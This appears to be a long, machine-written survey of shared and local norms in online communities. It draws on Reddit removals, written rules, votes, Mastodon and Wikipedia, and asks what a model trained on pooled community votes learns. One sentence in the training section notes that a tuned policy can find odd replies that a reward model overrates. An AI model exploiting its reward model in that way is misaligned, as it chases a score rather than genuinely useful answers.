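# Shared and Local Conversational Norms across Online Communities, and What a Model Trained on Their Pooled Feedback Learns

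## Online communities, their norms and the feedback they leave

An online community is a group of people who regularly talk to one another in the same place on the internet, such as a forum, a wiki or a chat server. Much of the research that compares the manners of such groups uses Reddit, a discussion site that opened in 2005. Reddit consists of topic communities called subreddits, which anyone can start. By 2017 there were more than a million, many of them abandoned. Their subjects ranged from basketball and depression to cats standing on their hind legs. Members post a link, a picture or some text, other people comment underneath, and readers vote each post or comment up or down.

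Reddit is useful for comparing communities because every subreddit runs on the same software under the same company. When two subreddits treat the same remark differently, the cause is probably the people in them. However, subreddits may share a norm only because Reddit governs them all.

### Norms, rules and values

A norm is an expectation, written or not, about how members of a community should behave, backed by approval or sanction. Conversational norms concern tone, civility, relevance, evidence, length, humour and how much members should disclose about themselves. A rule is a norm that a community has published. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) describes the line between the two as fluid, because moderators sometimes post a rule that they have long enforced quietly.

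Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, use "values" to mean the principles and ideals that a community's norms develop from. A community that values accuracy might have a norm of citing sources, whether or not it has a rule against unsourced answers.

The word "norm" can also mean either what people usually do or what they approve of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, called the first a descriptive norm and the second an injunctive norm, and showed in a hospital parking garage how differently the two can affect behaviour. They watched 139 people return to their cars, where each found a handbill under the windscreen wiper and no bin nearby. In alternating two-hour blocks, the experimenters either scattered wrappers and paper cups on the floor or cleared it of all litter. Shortly before reaching the car,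 each person met a confederate who either walked past or dropped a handbill in plain view. Among people who saw the handbill dropped, 54% littered in the dirty garage and 6% in the clean one. When the confederate only walked past, the figures were 32% and 14%. Disapproval of littering is presumably as strong in a dirty garage as in a clean one. The conditions differed in the evidence of what other people did there and in how sharply the confederate drew attention to it.

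A language model learns these two kinds of norm from different material. If it learns by predicting the next word of forum text, it picks up what people there commonly write, including insults. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) estimates that about 6% of comments in the most popular subreddits in 2016 broke norms that moderators in nearly all of those subreddits enforced. A model can learn that people disapprove of such comments only if its training data includes some sign of that disapproval.

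Online communities have their own ways of talking, and people pick them up. In *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities*, Koshy, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used 112 growing subreddits to test three accounts of how members write: they fully adopt the community's vocabulary, they keep writing as people do in the communities where they were active before, or they mix the two. The mixed account predicted unseen comments best, full adoption did nearly as well, and no adoption did far worse. Vocabulary is only a proxy for norms, and only for descriptive norms, meaning how members usually write. Still, the result would be hard to explain if subreddits differed only in subject.

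### Who governs a subreddit

Four layers of expectations apply to a comment on Reddit. The company sets the outermost layer in its *Content Policy*, whose 2024 version has eight rules for the whole site. Among other things, these rules forbid harassment, exposing private information, sexual content involving minors and illegal transactions. Paid administrators enforce the policy and can ban an entire community, as they did with five subreddits in June 2015.

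The layer beneath it is "Reddiquette", an informal code of 56 guidelines that users wrote. Volunteer moderators then set rules for their own subreddit, and these can be very local. The rules of r/otterable, for example, require every post to contain otters (Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues, 2018, *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*). The last layer is unwritten norms. Moderators of the question forum r/AskReddit, for example, were removing comments that used Wikipedia links to support an argument, although no posted rule forbade this.

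A subreddit's rules and removals are stronger evidence of what its moderators want than of what its members want. Moderators are volunteers from among the users, but in most communities nobody elects them and no procedure checks their power. Smith and Hill (2026), in *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit*, followed 316 subreddits that had been through a public quarrel involving moderators, in snapshots about five weeks apart. Between one snapshot and the next, the rules changed 10% of the time and the moderator team 31%. Change was more likely in periods when members complained more about the moderators, but members leaving made little difference, if any. Members therefore seem to have some influence, though the study is correlational and its sample leans towards large and quarrelsome subreddits.

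### What removals, rules and votes can establish

Community feedback is the record of approval and disapproval that a community leaves behind. Researchers have mostly worked from three parts of it.

A removal is a moderator's decision to take a contribution out of public view. Researchers who want to study removed text have to copy it before it disappears. Chandrasekharan and colleagues logged Reddit comments as people posted them, from May 2016 to March 2017, and checked each one again a day later. Reddit marks comments removed by moderators differently from those deleted by their authors, so the team could identify the removals. They analyzed 2.8 million removed comments from 100 leading subreddits.

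Removed comments are the best evidence available of what moderators act against, whether or not a written rule exists. A removal comes without a reason, so researchers must infer the norm from the text. Some removals are made by AutoModerator, a bot that moderators configure with lists of words and sites, and researchers can mistake a match on a crude list for a considered judgement. A norm that everybody follows produces no removals. The absence of a removal is also very weak evidence that a comment is acceptable. Park and colleagues estimated that moderators caught about one in twenty violations of widely shared norms in 2016 and one in ten in 2020, so labelling all surviving comments "acceptable" will mislabel many of them.

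Published rules are much easier to collect, and they state the norm outright. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) treats them as injunctive norms made explicit. Fiesler and colleagues found rules in 523 of 1,000 fairly popular subreddits, and estimated that only about a quarter of a wider set of 100,000 had any. The later *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) found a median of seven rules among the communities it studied. Seven short rules cannot cover much of what makes a reply welcome, and a posted rule may go unenforced for years. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) set out to list the norms of five subreddits for people recovering from opioid addiction. The 42 posted rules yielded six broad norms, such as not giving prescriptive guidance and respecting anonymity, but the study had to use signals from the community and earlier research to identify what members expect of good support.

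Votes come from a much wider group than the moderators, and they record approval as well as disapproval. *ValueScope* (2024) estimated unwritten norms from community feedback and found that every community it examined relied more on reward than on punishment. A researcher who looks only at removals therefore misses much of how a community steers its members.

The usual measure of feedback is a comment's score, its upvotes minus its downvotes. Raw scores are hard to compare across communities, because a middling joke in a subreddit with tens of millions of subscribers can outscore the best answer in a small one. Goyal and colleagues therefore ranked comments within each subreddit, calling those above the 95th percentile "high" and those below the 70th "low". *VASTU* (2026), which tests whether language models recognise what communities value, likewise has them predict whether a given comment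 would rank in its community's top 5%.

A high score only partly reflects what the community thinks of a comment. *Consumers and Curators* (2017) found that Reddit readers were about four times as likely to interact with the top post on a page as with the tenth. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) found that the earliest comments in mental health forums were of lower quality but drew more upvotes. Extra time on the page does not fully explain their lead, which was larger than in a simulation where votes arrived at a steady rate and were assigned at random among the comments already posted.

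Chance also affects scores. In the experiments reported in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), a single random upvote raised a post's eventual score on average but had no detectable effect on comments, while a single random downvote lowered the scores of both. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) roughly estimates that only 0.25% of daily visitors vote on what they view. Voters also respond to who is posting. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025) found that newcomers' posts had about 6% lower odds of a high score.

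Votes are still useful, because much of the noise in them averages out across thousands of comments. But the biases towards early comments and established authors remain, and votes measure approval rather than accuracy, however many there are.

### Three meanings of "shared core"

The shared core is the set of norms that hold in nearly all online communities, however different their subjects and members. The claim that such a core exists may mean three different things, and each requires separate evidence.

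The term "shared norms" may refer to prohibitions that nearly every community has, such as those against racist slurs. Moderators of a knitting forum and a football forum could both remove the same comment for containing one.

Shared norms may instead mean shared rewards, where the same qualities win approval nearly everywhere. Humour is the most likely example. But a quality that is popular in most communities can be unwelcome in the rest, and moderators of heavily moderated subreddits such as r/science remove attempts at jokes. A shared reward is thus a weaker guide to conduct than a shared prohibition, because avoiding slurs offends almost nobody, while someone who always jokes will eventually do so where jokes are unwelcome.

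Communities can also share the form of a norm but differ in its content. Many communities have the norm "stay on topic", and in r/otterable the topic is otters. Chandrasekharan and colleagues sorted norms into macro, meso and micro, according to how widely moderators enforced them. They classed the removal of opposing views about Donald Trump as macro, along with the removal of racist and homophobic slurs. Yet moderators removed pro-Trump comments in some subreddits and anti-Trump comments in others. They agreed on something like "respect our side", but would have disagreed about nearly every actual comment. The researchers suggest that moderators removed such comments because they derail discussion. This is plausible, and it would again mean that moderators made opposite decisions for the same purpose.

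A model cannot follow this norm without information about which community it is in. Counting the norm as shared is therefore a poor basis for training a model, though it is defensible for describing how communities work.

### How feedback trains a model

Training a language model on feedback usually starts with a model that has already learned to predict text. The developer then collects preference pairs, each consisting of two replies to the same prompt and a label for the preferred one. The labels can come from paid raters or from votes. To use votes, the developer takes two comments under one post and counts the higher-scoring one as preferred. Because early comments have a head start in collecting votes, a careful developer might keep only the pairs in which the later comment scored higher.

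The next step is to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a reply and gives the reply a score predicting approval. The labels contain no scores, only winners and losers, so something has to connect the two. The standard connection is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two replies, then

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

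The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the training labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual winner. The penalty is about 0.13 when the model scores the winner 2 higher and about 2.13 when it scores the loser 2 higher, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training.

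The formula uses only the difference between two replies' scores, so adding 10 to the score of every reply to a prompt changes no prediction. Pairs from r/science can therefore teach the model which of two answers r/science prefers, but not whether r/science has better conversation than r/funny. The formula also has no term for who judged the replies. If three quarters of the labels on a pair favour reply A over reply B, the best fit puts A's score about 1.1 above B's, whether the other labels came from careless judges or from a community with different norms.

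Finally the developer tunes the policy, which is the model that writes replies, seen as a rule for choosing what to say in each situation. The policy writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model:

objective = average score − β × (distance from the original model)

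where β sets how heavily drift counts. Without some such restraint the policy tends to find odd replies that score well only because the reward model never saw anything like them in training. After tuning, the policy can answer on its own. It needs neither the reward model nor the votes, and the person reading its reply has no way to tell whose approval shaped it.

In pooled training, a model learns from pairs drawn from hundreds of subreddits without being told which subreddit each pair came from. This raises the factual question of which kinds of approval and disapproval hold in nearly all communities and which hold in only a few. It also raises the practical question of what the model should learn from the pooled pairs, given that it will answer people who never joined any of those communities, in settings where no moderator has posted a rule.

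## What moderators remove in nearly every community

The main evidence that online communities share a core of prohibitions comes from a study by Chandrasekharan and colleagues. They trained one model per subreddit to predict which comments its moderators would remove, then ran every removed comment through every model. They used models because people rarely post the same comment in two subreddits, so there is no record of whether the moderators of a knitting forum would remove what the moderators of a football forum removed. Later researchers have reused the study's data and its list of norms, so any weakness in the method affects their work too.

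### From removals to norms

The team began with about 4.6 million removed comments. They discarded the notices that AutoModerator posts after a removal. They also discarded about a million replies to removed comments, because moderators often remove replies along with the offending comment. The rest came from 41,097 subreddits, most of which had fewer than ten removals. The team kept only subreddits with at least 5,000 removals and dropped 18 where most comments were not in English, such as r/france and r/brasil. That left 2.8 million comments to analyze, from 100 subreddits with an average of 5.8 million subscribers.

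This selection limits how far "nearly every community" generalizes, because subreddits qualified by removing a lot of comments. A permissive subreddit was therefore less likely to be included than a strict one of the same size.

Next the team trained a classifier for each subreddit to distinguish removed comments from an equal number of surviving ones, using their words and short phrases but not the surrounding conversation. On comments held back from training, the classifiers had a mean F1 score of 71.4%. F1 combines the proportion of flagged comments that moderators had really removed with the proportion of removed comments that the classifier flagged. The mean score is only 4.7 percentage points above the 66.7% that a classifier would get by flagging everything when half the comments are removed ones.

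Each classifier then predicted, for all 2.8 million comments, whether its own moderators would remove them. The answers form a matrix with a row for each subreddit and a column for each comment. Here is a small invented version, in which all four comments come from the science forum:

| | A racial slur aimed at another member | "The mods here are useless" | "Thank you for sharing this" | "My aunt had that and she was fine" |
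|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knitting forum | remove | keep | keep | keep |
| Football forum | remove | remove | keep | keep |
| History forum | remove | remove | remove | keep |
| Science forum | remove | remove | remove | remove |

All four classifiers would remove the slur, so it breaks a macro norm. Three would remove the complaint about moderators, so whether it breaks a macro norm depends on how much agreement the researchers require. If they sort the forums into two groups by similarity, the history and science forums end up together, and the bare thank-you breaks a meso norm of that group. The anecdote breaks a micro norm of the science forum. Only the science forum's row can be checked against what moderators did, because the other twelve answers are guesses about comments that nobody posted in those forums.

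The team applied a standard clustering method to the real matrix and chose ten clusters. Six contained between 3 and 43 subreddits, and the other four contained a single subreddit each. To find macro norms, the team took the comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers would remove. To find meso norms, they looked for comments that classifiers inside a cluster would remove and classifiers outside it would keep, and took the top 1%. They found micro norms the same way, using the four single-subreddit clusters.

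The last step was to put the norms into words. A topic model, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, sorted each set of comments into ten topics. Three annotators read ten typical comments from each topic, wrote down which norm the comments seemed to break, then settled their disagreements. They could not identify the norm in 32 of the 100 topics they reviewed.

### Eight macro, 21 meso and 15 micro norms

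The eight macro norms prohibit:

- misogynistic slurs
- racist or homophobic hate speech
- personal attacks
- telling people that they are too sensitive
- pornographic links
- verbal attacks on Reddit or on particular subreddits
- abusing or criticising moderators
- opposing political views about Donald Trump

Some of the meso norms are plausible because they suit their communities. A cluster of 22 subreddits that includes r/science, r/AskHistorians and r/NeutralPolitics removes jokes, sarcasm and personal reactions. Others are much less plausible. The cluster of 43, which contains r/nba, r/depression, r/The_Donald and r/hillaryclinton, supposedly has a norm against "excessive hedging", such as saying that something is "not necessarily what they meant". The moderators of all these subreddits are unlikely to remove a comment for that. People probably write such things in the arguments that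 moderators shut down, and the classifiers learned the phrasing.

The micro norms include bans on diet advice and half-remembered high-school science in r/askscience. They also include a ban on calling out an earlier author's flaws in r/creepyPMs, a support forum for people who have received unpleasant messages. Only the four isolated subreddits could yield micro norms, so the total of 15 doesn't show how many local norms Reddit has.

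Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, found very local norms in subreddits that the clustering had put into large clusters. For each subreddit, they trained a model on the same removals to estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely moderators were to remove a comment containing a given phrase. In r/fantasyfootball, phrases such as "should I use" scored far above their average elsewhere. That subreddit has a rule against separate threads about one's own team, and people who write "should I use" are usually asking about theirs. In r/Games, the names of some games and companies scored high. The researchers read the comments and found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies, which no one would expect from common rules such as "be civil".

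### Critics, immigrants, thanks and Trump

Moderators who remove criticism of moderators have a personal stake in the decision, which is one reason not to assume that a model should adopt every macro norm. They also seem to enforce this norm more strictly than most others. Park and colleagues asked trained annotators to label samples of removed and surviving comments, and estimated that in 2016 moderators removed 26% of the comments that abused or criticised moderators but only 4% of the misogynistic or vulgar ones.

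Subreddits differ in how readily they remove comments that mention moderators. Kim and colleagues' models gave the word "mod" on its own an average score of 0.68, but scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.99 across subreddits. When the researchers had chatbots write 50 harmless comments that mentioned moderators, 16 of 60 classifiers flagged every one. In 34% of subreddits, more than 80% of the comments containing the word had been removed. The 80% overstates the removal rate on Reddit, because removed comments made up half the data but, by the researchers' estimate, only about 5% of comments on the site. After correcting for this, 80% in the data corresponds to about 17% on Reddit, still more than three times the usual rate.

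There is also direct evidence that some moderators tolerate criticism. *On Positive Moderation Decisions* (Samory, 2021) studied 49 subreddits that publish their moderation logs, which record approvals as well as removals. Discussion of moderation, including accusations that moderators abuse their power, made up 11% of the comments that moderators explicitly approved. Subreddits that publish their logs are probably more tolerant of criticism than most. Still, it seems that moderators nearly everywhere remove abuse directed at them, while communities differ on whether members may complain about moderation.

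A norm against hostility towards Muslims and immigrants appears only as a meso norm, in r/videos, r/gifs and r/OldSchoolCool. Chandrasekharan and colleagues conclude that most of Reddit does not treat such hostility as a violation, which would mean that 97 large communities prohibit racist slurs but allow the hostility. The evidence is too weak to support this conclusion. Their example of a violation likens immigrants to rubbish without using a slur, and classifiers that work from words and short phrases will often miss such comments. As the researchers acknowledge, a classifier also cannot learn a norm that members seldom break, and few people discuss immigration in, for example, a subreddit for trading Pokémon. When Park and colleagues reused the list, they widened "racist or homophobic" hate speech to "bigotry", which also covers attacks on religious groups. That was their judgement about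 how to fit the data, so it does not show that communities share the wider norm.

Comments that only say thank you appear as violations in two clusters and in r/AskReddit and r/askscience, 23 subreddits in all. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that moderators see them as clutter for everyone except the person thanked, which makes sense in a forum that people consult as an archive. But moderators may have removed some of these comments for other reasons. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) found that almost 40% of the comments in five years of logs from 24 subreddits were there because moderators had acted on an entire thread. Chandrasekharan and colleagues discarded replies to removed comments, but a thank-you posted directly under a removed post would have stayed in their data.

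The Trump norm looks like a mixture of two norms. One is against politics in places meant for something else. The word "Trump" scored 1.00 in r/Games and 0.93 in r/history but only 0.58 in r/politics, where it is on topic. The other is against politics the moderators oppose. *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* (Godfrey, 2024) is an interview with Justin Huang, a marketing professor who studied removals in over a hundred subreddits with two colleagues. They found that moderators were more likely to remove comments that opposed their own politics, and that the bias was not limited to one side. So moderators probably remove these comments only partly to keep discussions from being derailed.

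### Whether the agreement is real

Moderators removed each comment in the study from one subreddit. The matrix has about 283 million cells, and only 1% of them pair a comment with a subreddit where it was posted. The claim that moderators agree therefore rests on agreement among classifiers, and it depends on how well the classifiers predict moderators' decisions on unfamiliar comments.

Samory's logs allow a test of this. Like Chandrasekharan and colleagues, he trained classifiers to separate removed comments from surviving ones, most of which no moderator had reviewed. Their median accuracy across subreddits was 74%. When he had them separate removed comments from ones that a moderator had examined and approved, accuracy fell to 58%, and they recognised only 46% of the approved comments. Approved comments often contained swearing, sarcasm and accusations, much like removed ones. Such classifiers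 may therefore be better at predicting which comments a moderator will want to look at than what the moderator will decide. If so, some of the agreement among the 100 classifiers is about which comments seem to need review.

*Crossmod*, a 2019 paper, reports a more favourable result from a small trial of a moderation tool that combines many classifiers trained on past decisions. Four moderators from two subreddits, each with over 10 million subscribers, reviewed comments the tool had scored and said they would have removed 95.3% of those it flagged. This is the most direct support for the method because the moderators were judging the tool's own selections. But a result from two subreddits cannot establish what moderators in a hundred would do, and moderators may be stricter when researchers ask them than when a member might complain.

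Kim and colleagues trained a single classifier on pooled comments from 60 subreddits, without labels showing which subreddit each came from, and compared it with classifiers trained on one subreddit each. Given one removed and one surviving comment from the same subreddit, the separate classifiers scored the removed one higher 90% of the time and the pooled classifier 80%, where guessing would give 50%. Much of what moderators remove is therefore recognisable without knowing the community, although knowing it helps considerably.

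Even this result may be partly an artefact, because removed and surviving comments can differ in ways that have nothing to do with norms. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) paired removed posts from nine of the same subreddits with kept posts collected separately, and found that a classifier could partly tell the two apart by the period they came from. After the kept posts were collected again to fix this, a simple classifier's score fell from 0.806 to 0.760 on the five humour-related subreddits. Chandrasekharan and colleagues should have avoided this problem because they took both kinds of comment from the same stream, but Kim and colleagues may not have, because they took surviving comments from only two of the months that the removals cover.

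Some removals are mistakes. In the logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, two moderators took opposite actions in about one case in seven. In 87% of these disputes, a bot acted first and a human last, usually to restore what the bot had removed. One filter for transgender topics, set to catch the letters "tren", removed a comment containing the word "entrenched". Chandrasekharan and colleagues checked each comment after a day, so their data leaves out only the errors that a human had fixed by then. Many subreddits run similar word lists, so a hundred classifiers could agree partly because they learned from the same crude filters.

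### What the threshold does to the core

The list of macro norms also depends on how many classifiers have to agree. The original list used a threshold of 96 out of 100. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan and Gilbert, 2019) released the data and gave the threshold as 85. Its list has the same eight norms, except that name-calling appears alongside telling people they are too sensitive.

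This is weaker evidence of a stable core than it looks, because the method could hardly have produced a longer list. However many comments pass the threshold, the topic model sorts them into ten topics and annotators give each topic a norm. The researchers also tried 20 topics and found no new kinds of norm, which is somewhat reassuring. But the later paper describes its norms as a product of the earlier work, so the two lists should not count as independent results.

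A high threshold favours norms that people break in predictable words. Suppose all 100 communities would remove a comment, and each classifier has a 71% chance of recognising it, independently of the others. Around 71 classifiers would then flag it. The chance that 85 or more would flag it is just under one in a thousand, and 96 would practically never do so. Real classifiers are often right or wrong about the same comments, so they often agree more than this. But a comment that 96 of them flag must still be far easier to recognise than the typical removed comment.

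Private information is harder to recognise in this way than slurs are, because every name and address is different. Reddit forbids exposing it anywhere on the site, but the eight macro norms don't include that prohibition. Promotional spam appears only as a meso norm of three subreddits, although moderators probably don't welcome it anywhere. So the list probably leaves out several prohibitions that nearly all communities share.

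Lowering the threshold would bring some of these in, along with many false alarms. Park and colleagues trained new classifiers for the 97 subreddits that still existed, and the first author then read 1,000 comments to see which of them broke at least one of the eight macro norms:

| Classifiers that flagged the comment (of 97) | Comments that broke a macro norm |
|---|---|
| fewer than 80 | 1% |
| 80 to 84 | 9.5% |
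| 85 to 89 | 12% |
| 90 or more | 28% |

Agreement among classifiers is informative, since the share rises with each step. But even when 90 or more agreed, 72% of the comments broke none of the eight norms. Some of these may have broken a shared norm that is not on the list, but the classifiers must also share a tendency to flag harmless comments. In one of the samples that Park and colleagues drew from r/videos, at least 80 classifiers flagged a quarter of all surviving comments, and no large subreddit removes close to a quarter of its comments.

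A strict threshold therefore misses shared norms that have no typical vocabulary, while a loose one counts shared errors as shared norms. The data are not enough to determine how many macro norms there are. The evidence for a macro norm is strongest for the prohibitions on slurs and direct personal abuse, where the classifiers agree, the annotators could name the norm easily and the wording leaves little doubt. Even there, communities differ in what they tolerate. Kim and colleagues sorted personal attacks into nine types and found that direct insults to someone's intelligence averaged a score of 0.84, while phrases such as "you have no idea" averaged 0.56. Some subreddits were unusually tolerant of one type without being tolerant in general.

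### How often people break macro norms

To measure how common violations are, Park and colleagues used classifiers to pick out suspicious comments, then had three trained annotators judge each comment in a sample. The share of surviving comments that broke a macro norm fell from about 6% in 2016–17 to about 4% in December 2020, though the second estimate is rough. The share ranged from 0.9% in r/AskHistorians to 14.5% in r/politics. In 2016–17, personal attacks made up about half of the surviving violations and inflammatory political claims another 30%.

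In 2016–17, moderators removed 35% of comments with pornographic links but only about 4% of inflammatory political comments. Filters can catch links to known sites, but a person has to read a comment to recognize an insult to the other party's voters. Subreddits with more moderators per comment also left fewer violations up, which suggests that many stay up because no moderator saw them. A low removal rate would then be consistent with a real norm and too few volunteers to enforce it. Members' votes only weakly mark violations as unwelcome, so they do not reliably make up for the shortage. Violating comments had an average score of 7.3 in that period, compared with 10.3 for comments in general.

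Macro norms also account for few of the reasons moderators give. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) collected 11.8 million explanations that users received after a removal, 86% of them from bots. About half concerned the user's account, 17% formatting, and about 1% harmful or illegal content. Moderators probably feel less need to explain why they removed a racial slur than why they removed a badly formatted post, so harmful or illegal content likely makes up a larger share of removals than of explanations. Still, a norm can hold in nearly every community and account for only a small part of moderators' work.

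Park and colleagues warn that some communities reject a macro norm outright, so applying all eight norms across the whole site will make those communities look more abusive than they are. Subreddits for sexual content may welcome pornographic material, and political ones may allow inflammatory claims. In r/RoastMe, members post photographs of themselves and ask strangers to insult them, so a filter for personal attacks would remove much of what they came for. Sexual and political subreddits do not explain most of the violations, however. When the researchers left out the 17 subreddits on those subjects, the rate in the earlier period was still 5.3%.

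## Written rules, and why they resemble one another

Written rules offer a second way to look for a shared core of norms. Researchers have collected thousands of them, on Reddit and elsewhere, and found a few kinds of rule in most of the communities they studied. It is much less clear why these rules recur, and knowing the reason would help predict whether the same norms hold in unstudied communities.

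### What subreddits put in writing

In the first broad survey, Fiesler and colleagues read all 3,789 rules in their sample of 1,000 subreddits and sorted them into 24 overlapping categories. No specific subject was close to universal. Among the subreddits that had rules, 45% had a rule about how to format posts, 40% about being civil and 39% against off-topic posts. Only 24% had a rule against harassment and 20% against hate speech.

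The later survey found far more agreement. For *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues used archived copies of subreddits' front pages to collect 67,545 unique rules, which 5,225 English-language communities had posted between April 2018 and December 2023. These communities produced about two thirds of all activity on Reddit. The language model GPT-4o sorted the rules under 17 headings, nearly as reliably as trained people did. Some of the results, averaged over the whole period, were:

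| What the rule is about | Communities with such a rule |
|---|---|
| Spam, low-quality, off-topic or repeated posts | 75% |
| Respect for others | 72% |
| Format of posts | 44% |
| Advertising, self-promotion and selling | 43% |
| Links and outside material | 36% |
| Who may take part | 21% |
| Divisive subjects such as politics | 20% |
| Organised raids on other communities or mass voting | 9% |
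| Users' scores | 4% |

Much of the difference between the two surveys probably comes from how the rules were grouped. Leibmann and colleagues put spam, low quality, reposts and off-topic posts under one heading, and harassment, hate speech, trolling and general appeals for respect under another. A subreddit that bans reposts and one that only allows posts about otters therefore count as having the same kind of rule. The 75% mostly measures agreement that posts need some filter, and the filters may have little in common. The 72% is more informative, since "be civil" and "no harassment" would rule out many of the same comments. The later sample also leans towards busy subreddits, which write more rules.

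Counting written rules tends to understate how many communities hold a norm. Moderators may leave a rule out because they think it obvious, because the site already has it or because nobody has broken it yet. More than a quarter of the communities had no written rule about respect, but they may still not tolerate abuse. In the first survey, only 16% of the subreddits with rules repeated Reddit's site-wide ban on exposing private information, although the ban applies to all of them.

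A subreddit's subject affects its rules in predictable ways. In the first survey, 56% of art subreddits had a rule about copyright, 44% of entertainment subreddits had one about spoilers, and every drug-related subreddit restricted advertising. Some of these categories contained very few subreddits, but the larger survey shows a similar pattern. News communities were 1.58 times as likely as others to have rules about links, and meme communities were 2.75 times as likely to have rules about scores. Rules against spam and low-quality posts were common whatever the subject.

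More active communities also had more rules on average. Those with fewer than ten posts and comments a day had 4.3, and those with more than 10,000 had 9.3.

It is harder to tell whether members want these rules. Leibmann and colleagues classified 3.8 million posts and comments about how subreddits were run, far more of them negative than positive. After moderators added a rule, the positive share rose by 0.6 percentage points, but the gain had disappeared about six months later. Members also spoke more warmly of moderators where the rules described what to do than where they listed prohibitions, but that could be because friendlier communities are more likely to write rules that way.

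### Rules on other platforms

Mastodon is a useful comparison because no company governs it. It is free social networking software that runs on thousands of separate servers, and each server's administrators write their own rules. Servers normally exchange posts with one another, which is called federation, but an administrator can block any other server. In *Federating Governance*, Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong (2026) collected 28,910 rules from 6,660 servers, which ranged in size from one user to over two million. They machine-translated the rules that were not in English, about a third of the total, and then had a language model assign each rule to one or more of 19 topics, which it did with 76% accuracy.

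Hate speech made up 18% of the topic labels on Mastodon, harassment 12%, illegal content 10% and, at the low end, reposting 0.7%. The paper presents these as percentages of servers, but they add up to 100, so they must be shares of all the labels. This means that the rankings can be compared with Reddit's, but not the percentages themselves. Rules against abuse rank high on both platforms. Rules against off-topic posts are among the most common on Reddit but make up less than 2% of the labels on Mastodon, probably because a subreddit is for discussing a particular subject, whereas people on a Mastodon server usually post about whatever they like.

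Servers had much the same priorities regardless of size or subject. As on Reddit, larger servers had longer lists of rules. A server with ten times as many users tended to have 34% more rules and cover 23% more topics. Larger servers' rules were also harder to read.

Frey, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Governing online goods*, compared the form of rules across about 67,000 subreddits and two sets of game servers, 9,855 for Minecraft and 45 unlicensed ones for World of Warcraft. About nine in ten statements regulated behaviour, while the rest defined terms, roles or the community's purpose. More than four in five set out what people should or must do without naming a penalty. The proportions were similar on all three platforms, and the researchers conclude that founders arrive at this style "to some extent independently". Rules with the same form can still differ in content, as "you must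 not insult people" and "you must not sell gold" do. The classifications are also unreliable, since even the team's five most consistent coders agreed on how strict a statement was at a rate well below the usual standard.

Wikipedia allows a comparison across languages because each of its more than 300 language editions has its own community. *Rules and Rule-Making in the Five Largest Wikipedias* (Hwang and Shaw, 2022) examines 780 rule pages from the English, French, German, Japanese and Spanish editions over almost 20 years. Links between the editions connect pages on the same concept, so rules with a counterpart in another edition could be identified. The editions' sets of rules became more distinctive over time, while editors concentrated their work on the rules that the editions share. It seems that a common core can persist while each community adds local rules.

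Those shared rules may not have come from broad agreement. According to the Community Data Science Collective's *Replication data release for examining how rules and rule-making across Wikipedias evolve*, each edition created roughly 50–80% of its rules in its first five years. *Templates and sovereignty*, which also covers five language editions, argues that a relatively small group of users wrote many of the most important rules and presented their own judgement as community consensus.

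Communities with the same written rules can also behave very differently. All Wikipedias share a set of founding principles called the Five Pillars, which include writing from a neutral point of view. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) describes a near consensus among Wikipedians that the Croatian edition violated these principles from 2011 to 2020 through historical revisionism. One example was its article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime. Comparing only the written principles would not have revealed this difference between the Croatian edition and the others.

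### Rules about AI-generated content

Most common rules are older than the studies that count them, so researchers rarely see them spread. Rules about AI-generated content are an exception. Reddit let each subreddit decide whether to allow such content. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules of the 227,737 English-language subreddits that appeared in both its July 2023 and November 2024 collections. The number with a rule about AI rose from 1,348 to 2,808. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, the share with such a rule rose from 8% to 17%. The number of subreddits with any rules grew by only 8%, so a general increase in rule-writing does not explain the change.

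Subreddits about art or celebrities, where people share pictures, made up 31% of those with AI rules but only 6% of the other subreddits that had rules. Social support communities were underrepresented among those with AI rules.

The rules also differed in what they required. Of the 4,458 rules the researchers examined, 55% banned AI content outright, 24% banned it with exceptions and 18% asked members to disclose it. About 1%, in communities devoted to AI-made images, required AI content. One subreddit accepts AI-written salsa recipes if the member has made the salsa and posts a real photograph of it. The most common stated reasons were low quality, inauthenticity and low effort, and fewer than 1% of the rules mentioned inaccuracy.

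In November 2024, five in six of the largest subreddits had no rule against AI content, so such a rule was far from part of a shared core. Many more may have one by now. But written rules are an uncertain sign of how a community feels. Lloyd and colleagues point out that moderators usually write rules after an incident, so a rule shows that members once disagreed about something. Support communities may have few AI rules because their members already agree that a person asking for comfort should hear from another person.

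### Four explanations of the overlap

There are at least four reasons why separate communities might have similar rules, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The platform's owner imposes the rules | Similar rules under one owner, different rules under another |
| Founders copy from other communities | The same wording, spreading outwards from well-known communities |
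| Communities share members or moderators | The most similar rules where the most people overlap |
| Strangers who talk online run into the same problems | Similar rules in different words, wherever the problem occurs |

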